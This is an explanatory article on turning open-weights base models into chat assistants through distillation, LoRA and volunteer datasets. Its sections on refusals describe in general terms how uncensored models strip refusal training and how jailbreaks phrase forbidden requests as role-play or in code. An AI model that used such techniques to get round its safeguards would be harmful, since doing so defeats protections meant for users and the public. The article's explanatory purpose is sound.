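# Fine-tuning open-weights models to imitate chat assistants, and their uncensored variants

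## Open-weights models, chat assistants and refusals

An open-weights model is a language model whose weights anyone can download, run and change. Weights, or parameters, are the numbers that a neural network adjusts during training. The same weights encode a model's factual knowledge, its skill at tasks such as writing code, and its tendency to refuse some requests. Since early 2023, some developers outside the large AI laboratories have turned released models, above all Meta's Llama, into chat assistants by training them on answers that volunteers or stronger assistants wrote. A model that learns from another assistant's answers to behave like that assistant in general is called an imitation model. Others have released uncensored models, which are assistants that no longer refuse requests. Both kinds are derivatives, meaning models that someone makes by changing a released one.

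People can fine-tune open-weights models to imitate chat assistants or to stop refusing requests because an assistant's manner and its refusals come late in training, from comparatively few examples. Anyone with the weights can continue the training and change these behaviors.

### What a base model does with a question

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. A program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A base model has learned only to predict the next token, from a very large body of text.

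A base model continues a prompt with likely text, which may not be an answer even when the prompt is a question. In the RLHF Book's *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, the researcher Nathan Lambert gives the example of the prompt "What is the capital of France?" A base model might continue by asking for the capitals of Germany and Italy, since a list of questions is a plausible continuation. An assistant replies that the capital is Paris. The base model may well have the same fact in its parameters, but the user has to phrase the prompt so that the fact comes next, for instance by typing "The capital of France is".

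The programmer Willison (2023) pointed out in *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development* that Meta advised users of its first LLaMA models to write the start of a text for the model to continue. To get a poem, for example, a user would write "Here is a poem about pandas:". Willison called this "an enormous usability problem", and developers built the first community chat models to fix it.

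### Pretraining, instruction tuning and preferences

Pretraining produces the base model and accounts for most of the cost of development. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. When a company publishes its model's weights, others can use the results of pretraining without paying for it.

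Instruction tuning comes next. Developers train the base model further on pairs of requests and good answers. For a request $x$ and an answer $y$ of $n$ tokens, they adjust the parameters $\theta$ so as to make this quantity small, on average over all the pairs:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability that the model assigns to the answer's next token, given the request and the answer so far. The sum shrinks as the model assigns the written answer a higher probability. Pretraining uses the same formula on ordinary text. Fine-tuning uses requests paired with answers, and developers usually score only the answer's tokens, so the model learns to write replies and not users' questions.

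Developers also put every conversation into a fixed format, the chat template, which uses special markers to show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. So a tuned assistant is still continuing a text, but the text is now a transcript that stops where the assistant's reply should start.

Instruction tuning takes far less data than pretraining. The RLHF Book estimates that around a million prompts are enough for an excellent result. Soon after ChatGPT appeared, some of the best human-written datasets held only about 10,000 examples. Instruction tuning also changes the model's parameters in smaller steps. For OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, the peak learning rate (which sets how far each step moves the parameters) was thirty times lower in instruction tuning than in pretraining. In a classroom exercise with a small version of OLMo 2, the base model at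 first rambles and repeats the prompt, but after a few hundred steps it gives short answers and stops.

Training on written answers teaches a model what a good reply looks like, but not which of two passable replies is better. To teach that, developers collect preference data, which consists of two or more answers and a person's or model's judgement of which is better. The best-known way to use this data is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers train a second model to predict people's judgements, then train the assistant to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a later method, trains the assistant directly on the compared answers, without the second model.

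Actual pipelines have more steps than this outline. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes the Allen Institute's pipeline, which consists of pretraining, two further rounds of text training, instruction tuning, preference tuning, and a final round of reinforcement learning. The institute publishes the model from each stage, so outsiders can test what that stage changed.

### Where refusals come from

Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline requests, happens mostly in the two stages after pretraining, which is not itself meant to teach refusal. In instruction tuning, developers include harmful requests with refusals as the example answers. In preference training, they can add comparisons in which the refusal is the preferred response.

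Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, found that several popular instruction-tuned models of the time were highly unsafe because their makers had trained them only to be helpful. Adding a few hundred safety demonstrations, 3% of the tuning data, made a LLaMA model substantially safer with little loss of ability on standard benchmarks. With too many such examples, models began to refuse harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which draws on that work, gives the rule of thumb that making refusals about 5% of the data is often enough to get safe replies to about 95% of harmful prompts.

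OLMo 3 can be studied at each stage of training. Its developers included safety examples in both later stages, instruction tuning and preference training. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that one safety dataset, CoCoNot, supplied 10,957 of about 2.1 million instruction-tuning examples and another 2,203 examples for preference training. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) gave the seven-billion-parameter version harmful requests from two standard test sets at each stage and had another AI model judge whether the answers gave real help.

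| Stage of OLMo 3 Instruct | Unsafe answers, SORRY-Bench | Unsafe answers, AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| After instruction tuning | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Final model | 3.9% | 9.8% |

Nearly all the improvement came with instruction tuning. Preference training then made the model somewhat less safe, and the finished assistant did not return to its earlier level on either test. These results come from one small model, with one answer per request, so the order of events may differ elsewhere. The base model gave harmful help on 39% of requests, but it did not necessarily refuse the other 61%, since a model that rambles or answers with more questions gives no harmful help either.

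Fine-tuning teaches a model to refuse in the same way it teaches it to answer. In the formula above, a harmful request and its refusal are one more pair $(x, y)$ in the same average as a request for a pancake recipe and its answer, and training on either changes the same parameters. The model file contains no separate list of forbidden topics and no switch that turns refusals on or off. Researchers who study how models refuse look for "refusal circuits", groups of the network's ordinary components that together produce the behaviour. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) compares how different kinds of training shape these circuits. Because refusal is learned, further training can weaken it, on purpose or by accident.

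### A company's service and a downloaded file

Most people use a language model through a company's website, app or programming interface. The weights stay on the company's machines, which process every request, so the company has other safeguards besides refusal training. It can screen requests and answers with separate classifiers (smaller models that flag harmful content), watch for patterns of misuse, ban accounts, fix a weakness for all users at once, or withdraw the model.

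Refusal training is nearly the only safeguard left once people have downloaded a model's weights. Monitoring, classifiers and bans all depend on control over access, as Britain's AI Security Institute points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and a developer cannot impose them on copies that run on other people's computers. Refusal training is part of the weights, but in the institute's view anyone who has them can often reverse it easily. A developer also cannot take a release back. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face, the main public library of models, can delete a model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, that is a real barrier to casual misusers, but it does not remove copies that people have already saved or posted elsewhere.

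The developer's loss of control over open-weights models is also a large part of their appeal. According to AISI, the benefits include that users can keep their data on their own machines, adapt a model to a specialized task, and rely on a version that no provider can alter or retire. Some safety research also requires access to the weights.

The contrast is between two ways of accessing a model. Many companies also offer open-weights models as a hosted service, to which they can add filters. These filters apply to people who use the service but not to those who download the same model.

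"Open weights" is also a narrower claim than "open source", though companies and newspapers often use the terms interchangeably. Someone with only the weights can run and modify a model but cannot see what went into it or rebuild it. The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* therefore requires developers to supply details of the training data, the complete code, and the settings and weights, according to OODA Loop's *Open-source AI must reveal its training data, per new OSI definition*. Llama does not meet this definition, although Meta promoted it for years as open source.

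### From LLaMA to the models of 2026

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023, in four sizes from 7 to 65 billion parameters. The licence prohibited commercial use, and researchers had to apply for the weights. About a week later someone posted the files on a public forum, and Meta could not recover the copies. These were base models, so the people who had them wanted a way to make them answer questions. On 13 March a Stanford team introduced Alpaca, a LLaMA model it had tuned on machine-written answers. In July 2023 Meta released Llama 2 in base and assistant versions, under a licence that let all but the largest companies use it commercially without charge. Llama 3 and Llama 4 followed in 2024 and 2025 on similar terms.

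Quantization, which stores each parameter at lower precision, made it possible to run the leaked files on ordinary computers. The smallest LLaMA has about 6.7 billion parameters, which take up 13.48 gigabytes at 16 bits each and about 4 gigabytes at four bits each. Within weeks of the leak, Willison reported that hobbyists had run the four-bit version on a mobile phone and, at ten seconds per token, on a Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a bank card. Lower precision reduces accuracy somewhat, but usually leaves a model good enough for practical use.

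In late 2026, people who want to build a derivative usually start from a Chinese family, such as Qwen (Alibaba), GLM (Zhipu AI) or Kimi (Moonshot AI), or a Western one, such as Llama (Meta), Gemma (Google) or Mistral (from the French company of that name). The refusal-training experiments in *Beyond Shallow Alignment* start from Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen3 base models with eight or nine billion parameters, a size that individuals and university groups can afford to retrain. The flagship GLM and Kimi models are many times larger and compete on ability. In *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, Lambert (2026) counts more than twenty Chinese open-weights models that were better than the best Western one until October 2026. But he also finds that Western models attract far more users than Chinese ones of the same size and performance.

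Meta moved away from open weights after Llama 4 but has since partly returned to them. In August 2026 it released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that runs on a single consumer graphics card, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence (Davison, *Meta launches open AI model*, 2026). When it was released, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called for lower American barriers to open models so that they could compete with Chinese ones (Reuters, *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push*, 2026).

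A much larger model followed on 15 October. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a model with 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active at a time, that can run at home on two top-end Apple desktops with a combined terabyte of memory. At 16 bits per parameter, the weights alone would need about 1.6 terabytes, so this too depends on quantization. Meta gave the model extra safety training because the weights would be open. The model card, the description that accompanies the files, still advises anyone who deploys the model to add their own guardrails.

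The licence is more restrictive than Muse Glimmer's. By Lambert's reading, companies with revenue above $20 million a month need a separate agreement, products must display the words "Built with Muse", and every user must accept a list of prohibited uses. The terms also cover the model's outputs, so it is unclear whether people may lawfully train other models on them. Lambert expects many users to ignore the terms. As of late 2026, Meta keeps its more advanced system, Muse Wonder, closed (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*).

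### Uncensored models and jailbreaks

An uncensored model is a derivative whose maker has deliberately left out or removed refusal training. The maker either fine-tunes a base model on requests and answers that contain no refusals, or changes the parameters of a finished assistant until it stops refusing. A base model also has no refusal training, but it does not reliably answer requests, whereas an uncensored model still responds like an assistant.

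*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) distinguishes uncensoring, which permanently changes a model's weights, from jailbreaking, which leaves them unchanged. People often confuse the two. A jailbreak is a prompt that presents a forbidden request as, say, a role-play, or puts it in code or another language, in the hope that the model won't refuse. A jailbroken assistant will still refuse the same request if someone asks it plainly in the next conversation, and a company that learns of the trick can often block it. The maker of an uncensored model does the work once, and everyone who downloads a copy gets a model that answers plain requests.

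## How the first community chat models were built

In March 2023, anyone with the leaked LLaMA files had a capable base model but lacked the tens of thousands of request-and-answer pairs needed to turn it into an assistant. University groups could not afford to pay people to write them, so the first builders trained their models (the "students") on answers generated by OpenAI's models (the "teachers"). Most of what outsiders know about the early student models comes from release reports, the blog posts and papers in which builders describe the data, the training run, the cost and a first test.

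### Self-Instruct

The method is slightly older than LLaMA. In December 2022 Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Instruct*, set out to tune GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter base model, with almost no human-written data. They and their labmates wrote 175 seed tasks, each with one worked example. GPT-3 produced the rest in a repeating cycle:

1. **Requests.** A program wrote out eight existing tasks as a numbered list, six from the seeds and two from GPT-3's earlier output, and left the next number blank. Since a base model continues text, GPT-3 continued the list with new tasks.
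2. **Sorting.** GPT-3 labelled each new task according to whether it had a small set of possible answers, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review.
3. **Answers.** For most tasks GPT-3 wrote any input the task needed and then the answer. For tasks with a few fixed answers it chose the answer first and wrote an input to match. In the usual order the examples were lopsided: for a task about spotting grammar errors, GPT-3 mostly wrote correct sentences.
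4. **Filtering.** The program dropped any request whose wording was too close to one already in the pool. It also dropped tasks that mentioned images or graphs, duplicates, and examples that gave different answers to the same input. The surviving requests joined the pool.

This produced 52,445 requests with 82,439 worked examples and cost about $600 in OpenAI fees. One author checked a random sample of 200 and found that 92% of the requests described a valid task, but only 58% of the answers were correct and acceptable.

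Tuning GPT-3 on this material cost another $338 and still improved its answers. On 119 language tasks it had not trained on, its score for overlap with reference answers rose from 6.8 to 39.9 out of 100. An early version of InstructGPT, which OpenAI had tuned with human-written answers, scored 40.8. On a second test of 252 everyday requests written for the study, the tuned GPT-3 gave acceptable answers only 5% less often than InstructGPT.

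GPT-3 was fine-tuned on data it had generated itself, so the 175 seed tasks were its only outside source of knowledge. It mainly learned to treat a request as something to answer. Before tuning, it had usually produced irrelevant, repetitive text and failed to stop.

Wang and colleagues also varied the data and found that human ratings improved little beyond about 16,000 requests. Better answers helped more. GPT-3 did 10% better when a newer OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, rewrote every answer than when it trained on its own answers. They called this distillation, the general name for training one model on another's outputs.

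### Alpaca

In *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues used text-davinci-003 as the teacher from the start and the smallest LLaMA, with seven billion parameters, as the student. They began with the same 175 seed pairs but simplified the procedure. Their prompt, which Willison reproduced, asked for 20 varied tasks at once, gave three random seeds as examples, and had the teacher write the remaining requests, inputs and answers. It also set rules, such as avoiding repeated verbs and keeping each answer under 100 words.

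This produced 52,000 distinct requests with answers for less than $500. Tuning took three hours on eight A100s, Nvidia data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and cost less than $100. Together, the data and tuning cost less than $600, or under 1.2 cents per example.

To test Alpaca, its five student authors compared its answers with those of its teacher, text-davinci-003, on the everyday requests from *Self-Instruct*, without knowing which model had written which. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and text-davinci-003 won 89. The students were surprised that such a small model did so well, and acknowledged that the test was limited in scale and diversity. With only 179 decided comparisons, Alpaca's true win rate could be anywhere from about 43% to 58%. The judges were also not independent, since they had built Alpaca. According to Alpaca's model card, the team trained only one model at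 each size, so it did not know how much the results would vary between training runs.

The release report also lists Alpaca's failures. The model made up facts more often than its teacher, text-davinci-003, and named Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, though the capital has been Dodoma since 1974. It could produce toxic language, stereotypes and fluent misinformation. Its answers were usually shorter than ChatGPT's, which the researchers attributed to text-davinci-003's short answers. Their own 100-word limit probably contributed.

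Taori and colleagues banned commercial use for three reasons. LLaMA's licence did not allow it, OpenAI's terms prohibited using its output to develop competing models, and they had not built adequate safety measures. They put a public demo online, with a filter for harmful content and a statistical watermark in the text. They took it down on 21 March, about a week after the announcement, citing hosting costs and an inadequate filter, according to The Stanford Daily's *How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT* (2023).

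Alpaca's data and code stayed public. Its developers acknowledged that publishing the recipe could help people build harmful models, but argued that because the recipe was so simple, releasing the data and code added little risk once the recipe was known. According to the European Open Source AI Index, the team published the weights only as a difference from LLaMA's, so users need the original LLaMA files to reconstruct Alpaca.

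### Masking the request

The training loss for such pairs is the one given earlier, the negative log-probability of the answer's tokens. In practice a program joins the request and the answer into one sequence of tokens $z_1, \dots, z_T$ and multiplies each token's loss by a mask $m_t$, which is 0 for the request and 1 for the answer:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} m_t \log \pi_\theta(z_t \mid z_{<t})$$

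Suppose the request is "What is the capital of Tanzania?" and the teacher's answer is "Dodoma." The probabilities below are invented, and the example treats "Dodoma" as a single token.

| Token | Mask | Student's probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each token of the request | 0 | not scored | 0 |
| Dodoma | 1 | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| . | 1 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| Marker that ends the answer | 1 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
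| **Total** | | | **2.41** |

Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the total loss. If the probability of "Dodoma" rises to 0.80, the loss on that token falls to 0.22 and the total to 1.02. The student still takes the request as input, because every prediction depends on the tokens before it. The loss on the final marker trains the student to stop.

Masking is optional, but Wang and colleagues gave the request zero weight because that worked better in their experiments. In a conversation with several turns, the mask is 0 on everything the user wrote and 1 on every reply.

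The loss measures how closely the student model matches the teacher's answer, not whether that answer is correct. If the teacher had given the capital of Tanzania as "Dar es Salaam" instead of Dodoma, the same training would have made the student more likely to repeat the mistake.

### LoRA

Alpaca's training run changed all seven billion parameters. Training every parameter takes much more memory than running the model, because the program also stores the direction of each parameter's next adjustment and running averages of earlier ones. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) avoids most of this extra memory use. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) proposed it in *LoRA*, two years before LLaMA, on the hypothesis that adapting a model to a new task requires only a simple kind of change to its weights.

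Most of a language model's parameters sit in large matrices, which are grids of numbers. LoRA freezes each original matrix $W_0$ and adds a change that is the product of two thin matrices:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

For a matrix with $k$ inputs and $d$ outputs, $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns, where the rank $r$ is small. At rank 1, the change is like a multiplication table, in which each entry is the product of one number for its row and one for its column. At rank 8, the change is the sum of eight such tables.

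*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) uses the example of a matrix with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs. Full fine-tuning adjusts all $4096 \times 4096 = 16{,}777{,}216$ entries. LoRA at rank 8 adjusts $8 \times (4096 + 4096) = 65{,}536$ numbers, 1/256 as many. Since $B$ starts at zero, the model behaves like the original when training begins. After training, the builder can either add $BA$ to $W_0$ permanently, so that the tuned model runs as fast as the original, or publish $A$ and $B$ alone as a small file called an adapter.

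On GPT-3, Hu and colleagues cut the memory needed for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. The file saved for each tuned version shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

LoRA let people with one good graphics card use Alpaca's method. In late March 2023 Eric J. Wang, a Stanford graduate, published *Alpaca-LoRA*, code that repeated the training within five hours on a single RTX 4090 gaming card. It was not clear then whether LoRA produced a worse model than full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) tested ranks from 1 to 512 on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models. With small and medium-sized sets of instructions or worked reasoning, LoRA reached the same loss as full fine-tuning if it was applied to all the model's layers, whereas Hu and colleagues had applied it only to some. LoRA fell behind when the training set held more information than the adapter could store.

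Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) found in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* that the two methods leave weight matrices with very different structure even when they reach equal loss.

### Vicuna

Alpaca's requests were short, artificial and limited to one exchange. For Vicuna, a group of students and advisers from five universities instead collected about 70,000 real conversations with ChatGPT that people had posted on ShareGPT.com. According to LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023), published on 30 March, the group removed some inappropriate or low-quality chats and split long ones to fit the model's context window. The data set had only a third more examples than Alpaca's but was 40 times larger, because shared conversations run much longer.

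The builders trained the models on answers ChatGPT had already given its users, so they paid nothing to generate them. The only stated cost is training, which took a day on eight A100 GPUs. Renting spare cloud capacity at a discount cut this cost from $500 to about $140 for the 7-billion-parameter model and from about $1,000 to $300 for the 13-billion-parameter model.

LMSYS thought the requests used to test Alpaca were too easy, because the best chatbots answered them so well that people could hardly tell the answers apart. This is another reason to give little weight to a score of 90 to 89. The group had GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, write 80 harder questions in eight categories, such as role-play, programming and rough numerical estimates. GPT-4 also judged the answers, reading two models' responses side by side and scoring each out of 10, for a maximum total of 800.

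| Vicuna-13B against | Opponent's total | Vicuna's total |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-13B (base model) | 513 | 694 |
| Alpaca-13B | 583 | 704 |
| Bard (Google) | 664 | 655.5 |
| ChatGPT | 693 | 638 |

The claim in the report's title that Vicuna had "90%* ChatGPT Quality" comes from the last row, where Vicuna's score of 638 is 92% of ChatGPT's 693. The asterisk refers to a note describing the evaluation as "fun and non-scientific".

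Vicuna's 92% of ChatGPT's total score is easy to misread. GPT-4 rated Vicuna's answer as good as ChatGPT's or better on only 45% of the 80 questions. Vicuna's total on the same questions varied by 66 points depending on which model it was compared with, more than the 55 points that separated it from ChatGPT. The untuned base model earned 74% of Vicuna's total, so 92% can still leave a large gap. LMSYS also noticed that GPT-4 was a poor judge of programming and mathematics.

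The group later studied the method more carefully in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), which compared the verdicts of strong models with those of 58 experts and thousands of online volunteers. The models agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as the experts agreed with one another. This supports using GPT-4 to predict which answer people will prefer, though the preferred answer may not be correct.

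LMSYS released Vicuna's weights and code but not the training conversations. It limited the demo to non-commercial use and said it had not done enough work on the model to guarantee its safety.

### WizardLM

*WizardLM* (2023), by a team with members from Microsoft and Peking University, used ChatGPT to make existing requests harder. The team did this because people mostly write easy requests, whether for pay or while using ChatGPT.

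WizardLM started from Alpaca's 52,000 requests. In each of four rounds, a program chose one of six operations at random for each request. Five made the request more demanding by adding a constraint, asking for more depth, replacing general terms with specific ones, requiring more reasoning steps, or including complicated material such as a table or code. Each of these rewrites could add only 10 to 20 words, so that difficulty rose gradually. The sixth operation wrote a new and rarer request on a related subject. ChatGPT then answered the resulting requests.

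A filter removed rewritten requests that added nothing, copied phrases from the rewriting prompt, or led to an answer under 80 words long that contained "sorry". The team took such an answer as a sign that the request was too hard for ChatGPT. Refusals were often short and contained "sorry" too, so the filter probably removed many of them. Another developer soon released a deliberately uncensored WizardLM.

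The process took 624,000 calls to ChatGPT and yielded 250,000 requests. The paper does not state what the calls cost. For a fair comparison with Vicuna, the team trained the smallest LLaMA on a sample of 70,000 requests. Training took 70 hours on eight V100s, an older Nvidia chip.

Ten annotators then ranked four models' answers to 218 new requests covering 29 skills, without knowing which model wrote each one. WizardLM clearly beat the Vicuna of the same size on this test and narrowly beat it on Vicuna's own 80 questions. Against ChatGPT, WizardLM won 28.0% of comparisons, lost 40.8% and tied the rest. On the hardest requests, however, it won 42.9% and lost 35.0%.

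The result on hard requests, which the abstract highlights, is the weakest in the paper. The team used ChatGPT to decide which requests counted as hard. When GPT-4 judged the same models, it rated ChatGPT higher on hard requests, where WizardLM got about 88% of ChatGPT's score, compared with 78% overall. The team attributed the disagreement between GPT-4 and the human annotators to the annotators' preference for tidy formatting and the extra credit they gave to code that ran. If so, the result partly reflects presentation. Still, the comparison with Vicuna is more informative than anything in the earlier release reports, because the two models had the same base model and the same number of training examples, so the choice of requests is a likely reason for the difference.

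### Community fine-tuning in 2026

Today's builders use the same loss on newer models. In an August 2026 report quoted by Constellation Research, Hugging Face counted 151,448 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models on its site, 4.7 times as many as for Llama, with 180 to 210 new ones a day. Alibaba puts the number at more than 300,000 (Fortune, 2026). Many derivatives are only quantized copies, so neither figure is a count of newly trained assistants. Qwen comes in more than 460 versions, which gives builders a wide choice of sizes.

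Adapters are now commonplace. Hugging Face (2026) hosted more than two million public models by the end of 2025, and describes a shift from downloading models to making fine-tuned versions and adapters. *LoRA Without Regret*, Hugging Face's guide to repeating the Thinking Machines experiments, reports that LoRA uses about 67% of the compute of full fine-tuning.

The training data has changed as well. The datasets that Thinking Machines used, Tulu 3 and OpenThoughts3, focus on following instructions and reasoning. Builders can also use reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which doesn't require a teacher to write solutions. The model makes many attempts at each problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely.

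This kind of training suits small adapters. In one experiment by Thinking Machines, a model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 mathematics problems. If each attempt yields one bit of information, right or wrong, the run yields about 320,000 bits. Even a rank-1 adapter for an eight-billion-parameter Llama has three million parameters, enough to hold that many times over. Rank-1 adapters did as well as full fine-tuning in the experiments.

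It is now harder to tell what fine-tuning has taught a model. Thinking Machines chose Llama for this experiment because Alibaba had already pretrained Qwen on material that improves mathematical performance. A tuned Qwen model's good score may therefore come mostly from Alibaba's work rather than from the fine-tuning.

### Cost and parity

The release reports are good evidence that the method works and that its last step is cheap, because others could repeat the method. *Alpaca-LoRA* did so within weeks, LMSYS extended Alpaca's training scripts, and the WizardLM team built on Alpaca's requests. The Stanford Daily reported that more than 2,400 people had copied Alpaca's code by early April 2023.

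The advertised prices leave out most of what went into the models. Alpaca's tuning took 24 chip-hours, while LMSYS gives 82,000 for pretraining the LLaMA model it was built on, about 3,400 times as many. Alpaca's $600 price also excludes nearly two months of work by eight researchers and OpenAI's spending on the teacher model. One of the researchers, Tatsunori Hashimoto, told The Stanford Daily that much of Alpaca's performance came from LLaMA and that the base model was "still a key bottleneck".

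These reports also cannot show that a student matches its teacher. Their tests measured which answer a reader preferred, on a few hundred requests at most. *Self-Instruct* reports that GPT-3's score rose almost sixfold after training on its own answers, which were often wrong. A student can therefore improve greatly on such tests by learning to respond like an assistant, without gaining the teacher's knowledge or skill. The builders reported weaknesses in areas where style helps least: reasoning and mathematics for Vicuna, and those plus programming for WizardLM. Measuring the gap between student and teacher requires questions with checkable answers and students that differ only in their training data. Other researchers ran such tests within months.

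## Open datasets, from OpenAssistant and RedPajama onwards

Alpaca, Vicuna and WizardLM were trained on text generated by OpenAI's models, so OpenAI's terms restricted their use. In early 2023 other groups began to make training data that anyone could use, some by asking people to write it. They published the data as well as the models, so outsiders can read the examples a model was trained on, count the refusals among them, and test the effect of changing them.

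### OpenAssistant

OpenAssistant was an attempt to build an open alternative to ChatGPT with volunteers. It began in January 2023 under LAION, a non-profit that publishes open datasets. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes how more than 13,500 people wrote and reviewed the project's conversations one message at a time.

One volunteer wrote an opening request, others replied as the assistant, and others continued as the user. Several people could answer the same message, so the messages formed a tree. Any path from the opening request to a later message is a conversation. The website assigned volunteers single messages to write or review, so the project lost little work when someone left.

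Volunteers also checked one another's messages. They flagged spam, personal information, hate speech and sexual content, and rated messages on five-point scales for qualities such as creativity, politeness and harmlessness. When a message had several assistant replies, volunteers ranked the replies. Accuracy and helpfulness came first, so an admission of ignorance belonged below a correct answer but above a wrong one.

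The project collected about three rankings for each set of replies and merged them with ranked pairs, a voting method that accepts majority preferences from strongest to weakest and skips any that contradict those already accepted. If two volunteers rank three replies A, B, C and a third ranks them B, A, C, the method first accepts the unanimous preferences for A and B over C. It then accepts the two-to-one preference for A over B, which contradicts neither of the others, so the merged order is A, B, C.

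| OpenAssistant Conversations, first release | Number |
|---|---|
| Messages | 161,443 |
| – written as the user | 91,829 |
| – written as the assistant | 69,614 |
| Machine-written messages included in the total | 8,576 |
| Languages | 35 |
| Quality ratings | 461,292 |
| Conversation trees | 66,497 |
| Trees with only an opening request | 52,159 |
| Complete trees | 10,968 |

The number of trees makes the dataset look larger than it is, because 78% of them are a single unanswered request. Kilcher and colleagues recommend using the complete trees, which hold 92,365 messages, for most training.

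OpenAssistant advertised a survey of its volunteers on its Discord chat server and received 270 answers, from about 2% of contributors. Respondents were 89.1% male, with a median age of 26. More than 95% were glad they had taken part, though people who disliked the project had probably left the server. A small number of very active users wrote a large share of the messages, most of them in English or Spanish, so the human preferences in the data are largely those of a few young male enthusiasts.

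Some volunteers also pasted in answers from ChatGPT. Moderators banned those they caught, and the project searched for telltale phrases such as "as a large language model". Kilcher and colleagues acknowledge that some machine-written text probably remains.

The team fine-tuned base models from the Pythia, LLaMA and Falcon families on the data. The table gives some of the results. A GPT-style judge produced the chat ratings, and the programming score is the share of short exercises solved.

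| Model | Chat rating | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 1110 | 72% |
| Falcon-40B, top-ranked OpenAssistant conversations | 1192 | 9% |
| Falcon-40B, mixed data | 1053 | 13% |
| LLaMA-30B, instruction tuning only | 979 | 20% |
| LLaMA-30B, with RLHF added | 1068 | 15% |

One Falcon model got a better chat rating than ChatGPT but solved an eighth as many programming exercises. Training on data from people instead of ChatGPT had not removed the gap between conversational style and ability. On a set of standard language tasks, tuning raised Falcon's average score by about two points and left Pythia's unchanged. These results are weaker than the "consistent improvements" reported in the abstract.

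RLHF improved LLaMA's chat rating and, very slightly, its score on the language tasks, but lowered its programming score. Kilcher and colleagues suspect that the uneven results were partly due to their rankings. OpenAssistant's volunteers had ranked answers written by people, whereas OpenAI had trained its reward model on rankings of its own model's answers.

The "mixed data" also contained ChatGPT output. Nearly a fifth of its roughly 88,000 examples came from Vicuna's collection of shared ChatGPT conversations, and about a third were OpenAssistant conversations.

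On 24 October 2023 Kilcher announced the end of the OpenAssistant project. According to Willison, in *OpenAssistant is Completed*, the organisers could no longer justify the work of running the servers and moderating, though they pointed out that other teams had trained models on the data. LAION lists a second and final version of the dataset, oasst2.

### RedPajama and Dolly

RedPajama is a corpus for pretraining base models, though people often mistake it for a feedback dataset like OpenAssistant. Meta had released LLaMA's weights but not its training data, and had described each of the data's seven sources in about a paragraph. In *RedPajama*, Weber, Fu and colleagues (2024) explain how they rebuilt the data from those descriptions.

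The first version of RedPajama has 1.2 trillion tokens. Web pages make up 87%, and the rest is code, books, scientific papers, Wikipedia, and questions and answers from Stack Exchange. The team had to guess some details of Meta's dataset, such as which snapshots of the web it used. They later withdrew one collection of books over copyright.

To test the copy, the team trained base models called RedPajama-INCITE, with three and seven billion parameters. The larger one scored 4.1 points below the LLaMA model of the same size on a standard set of tasks. Weber and colleagues attribute the gap partly to their supercomputer's older chips, which forced a lower learning rate, and partly to unidentified differences between their data and Meta's.

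The confusion probably comes from the chat versions of these models, which carry the RedPajama name. Their makers tuned them on OpenAssistant conversations and Dolly 15k, so their behaviour as assistants came from those two datasets, not from RedPajama.

The second version of RedPajama has more than 100 trillion tokens of raw web text in five languages, from 84 snapshots taken between 2014 and 2023. It includes 46 quality measures for about half of this text, so users can choose their own filters. It too is for pretraining only.

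Dolly 15k is a set of about 15,000 requests and answers that more than 5,000 employees of the software company Databricks wrote in March and April 2023. Databricks had first tuned a model on Alpaca's data, but OpenAI's terms prevented customers from using that model commercially. The employees' answers had no such restriction. The dataset covers ordinary tasks such as summarising and brainstorming, though later experiments showed that fine-tuning a finished assistant on even harmless data like this can weaken its refusals.

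### How rankings train a model

Developers can train on Dolly's answers directly with the instruction-tuning loss described earlier. Rankings need a different loss because they record only which answers are better. Developers first split each ranking into pairs. Four ranked answers, for example, give six pairs, each with a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$ to the same request $x$.

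The usual way to interpret such pairs is the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score, called its reward $r$, and that the chance of someone preferring one answer to another depends only on the gap between their rewards:

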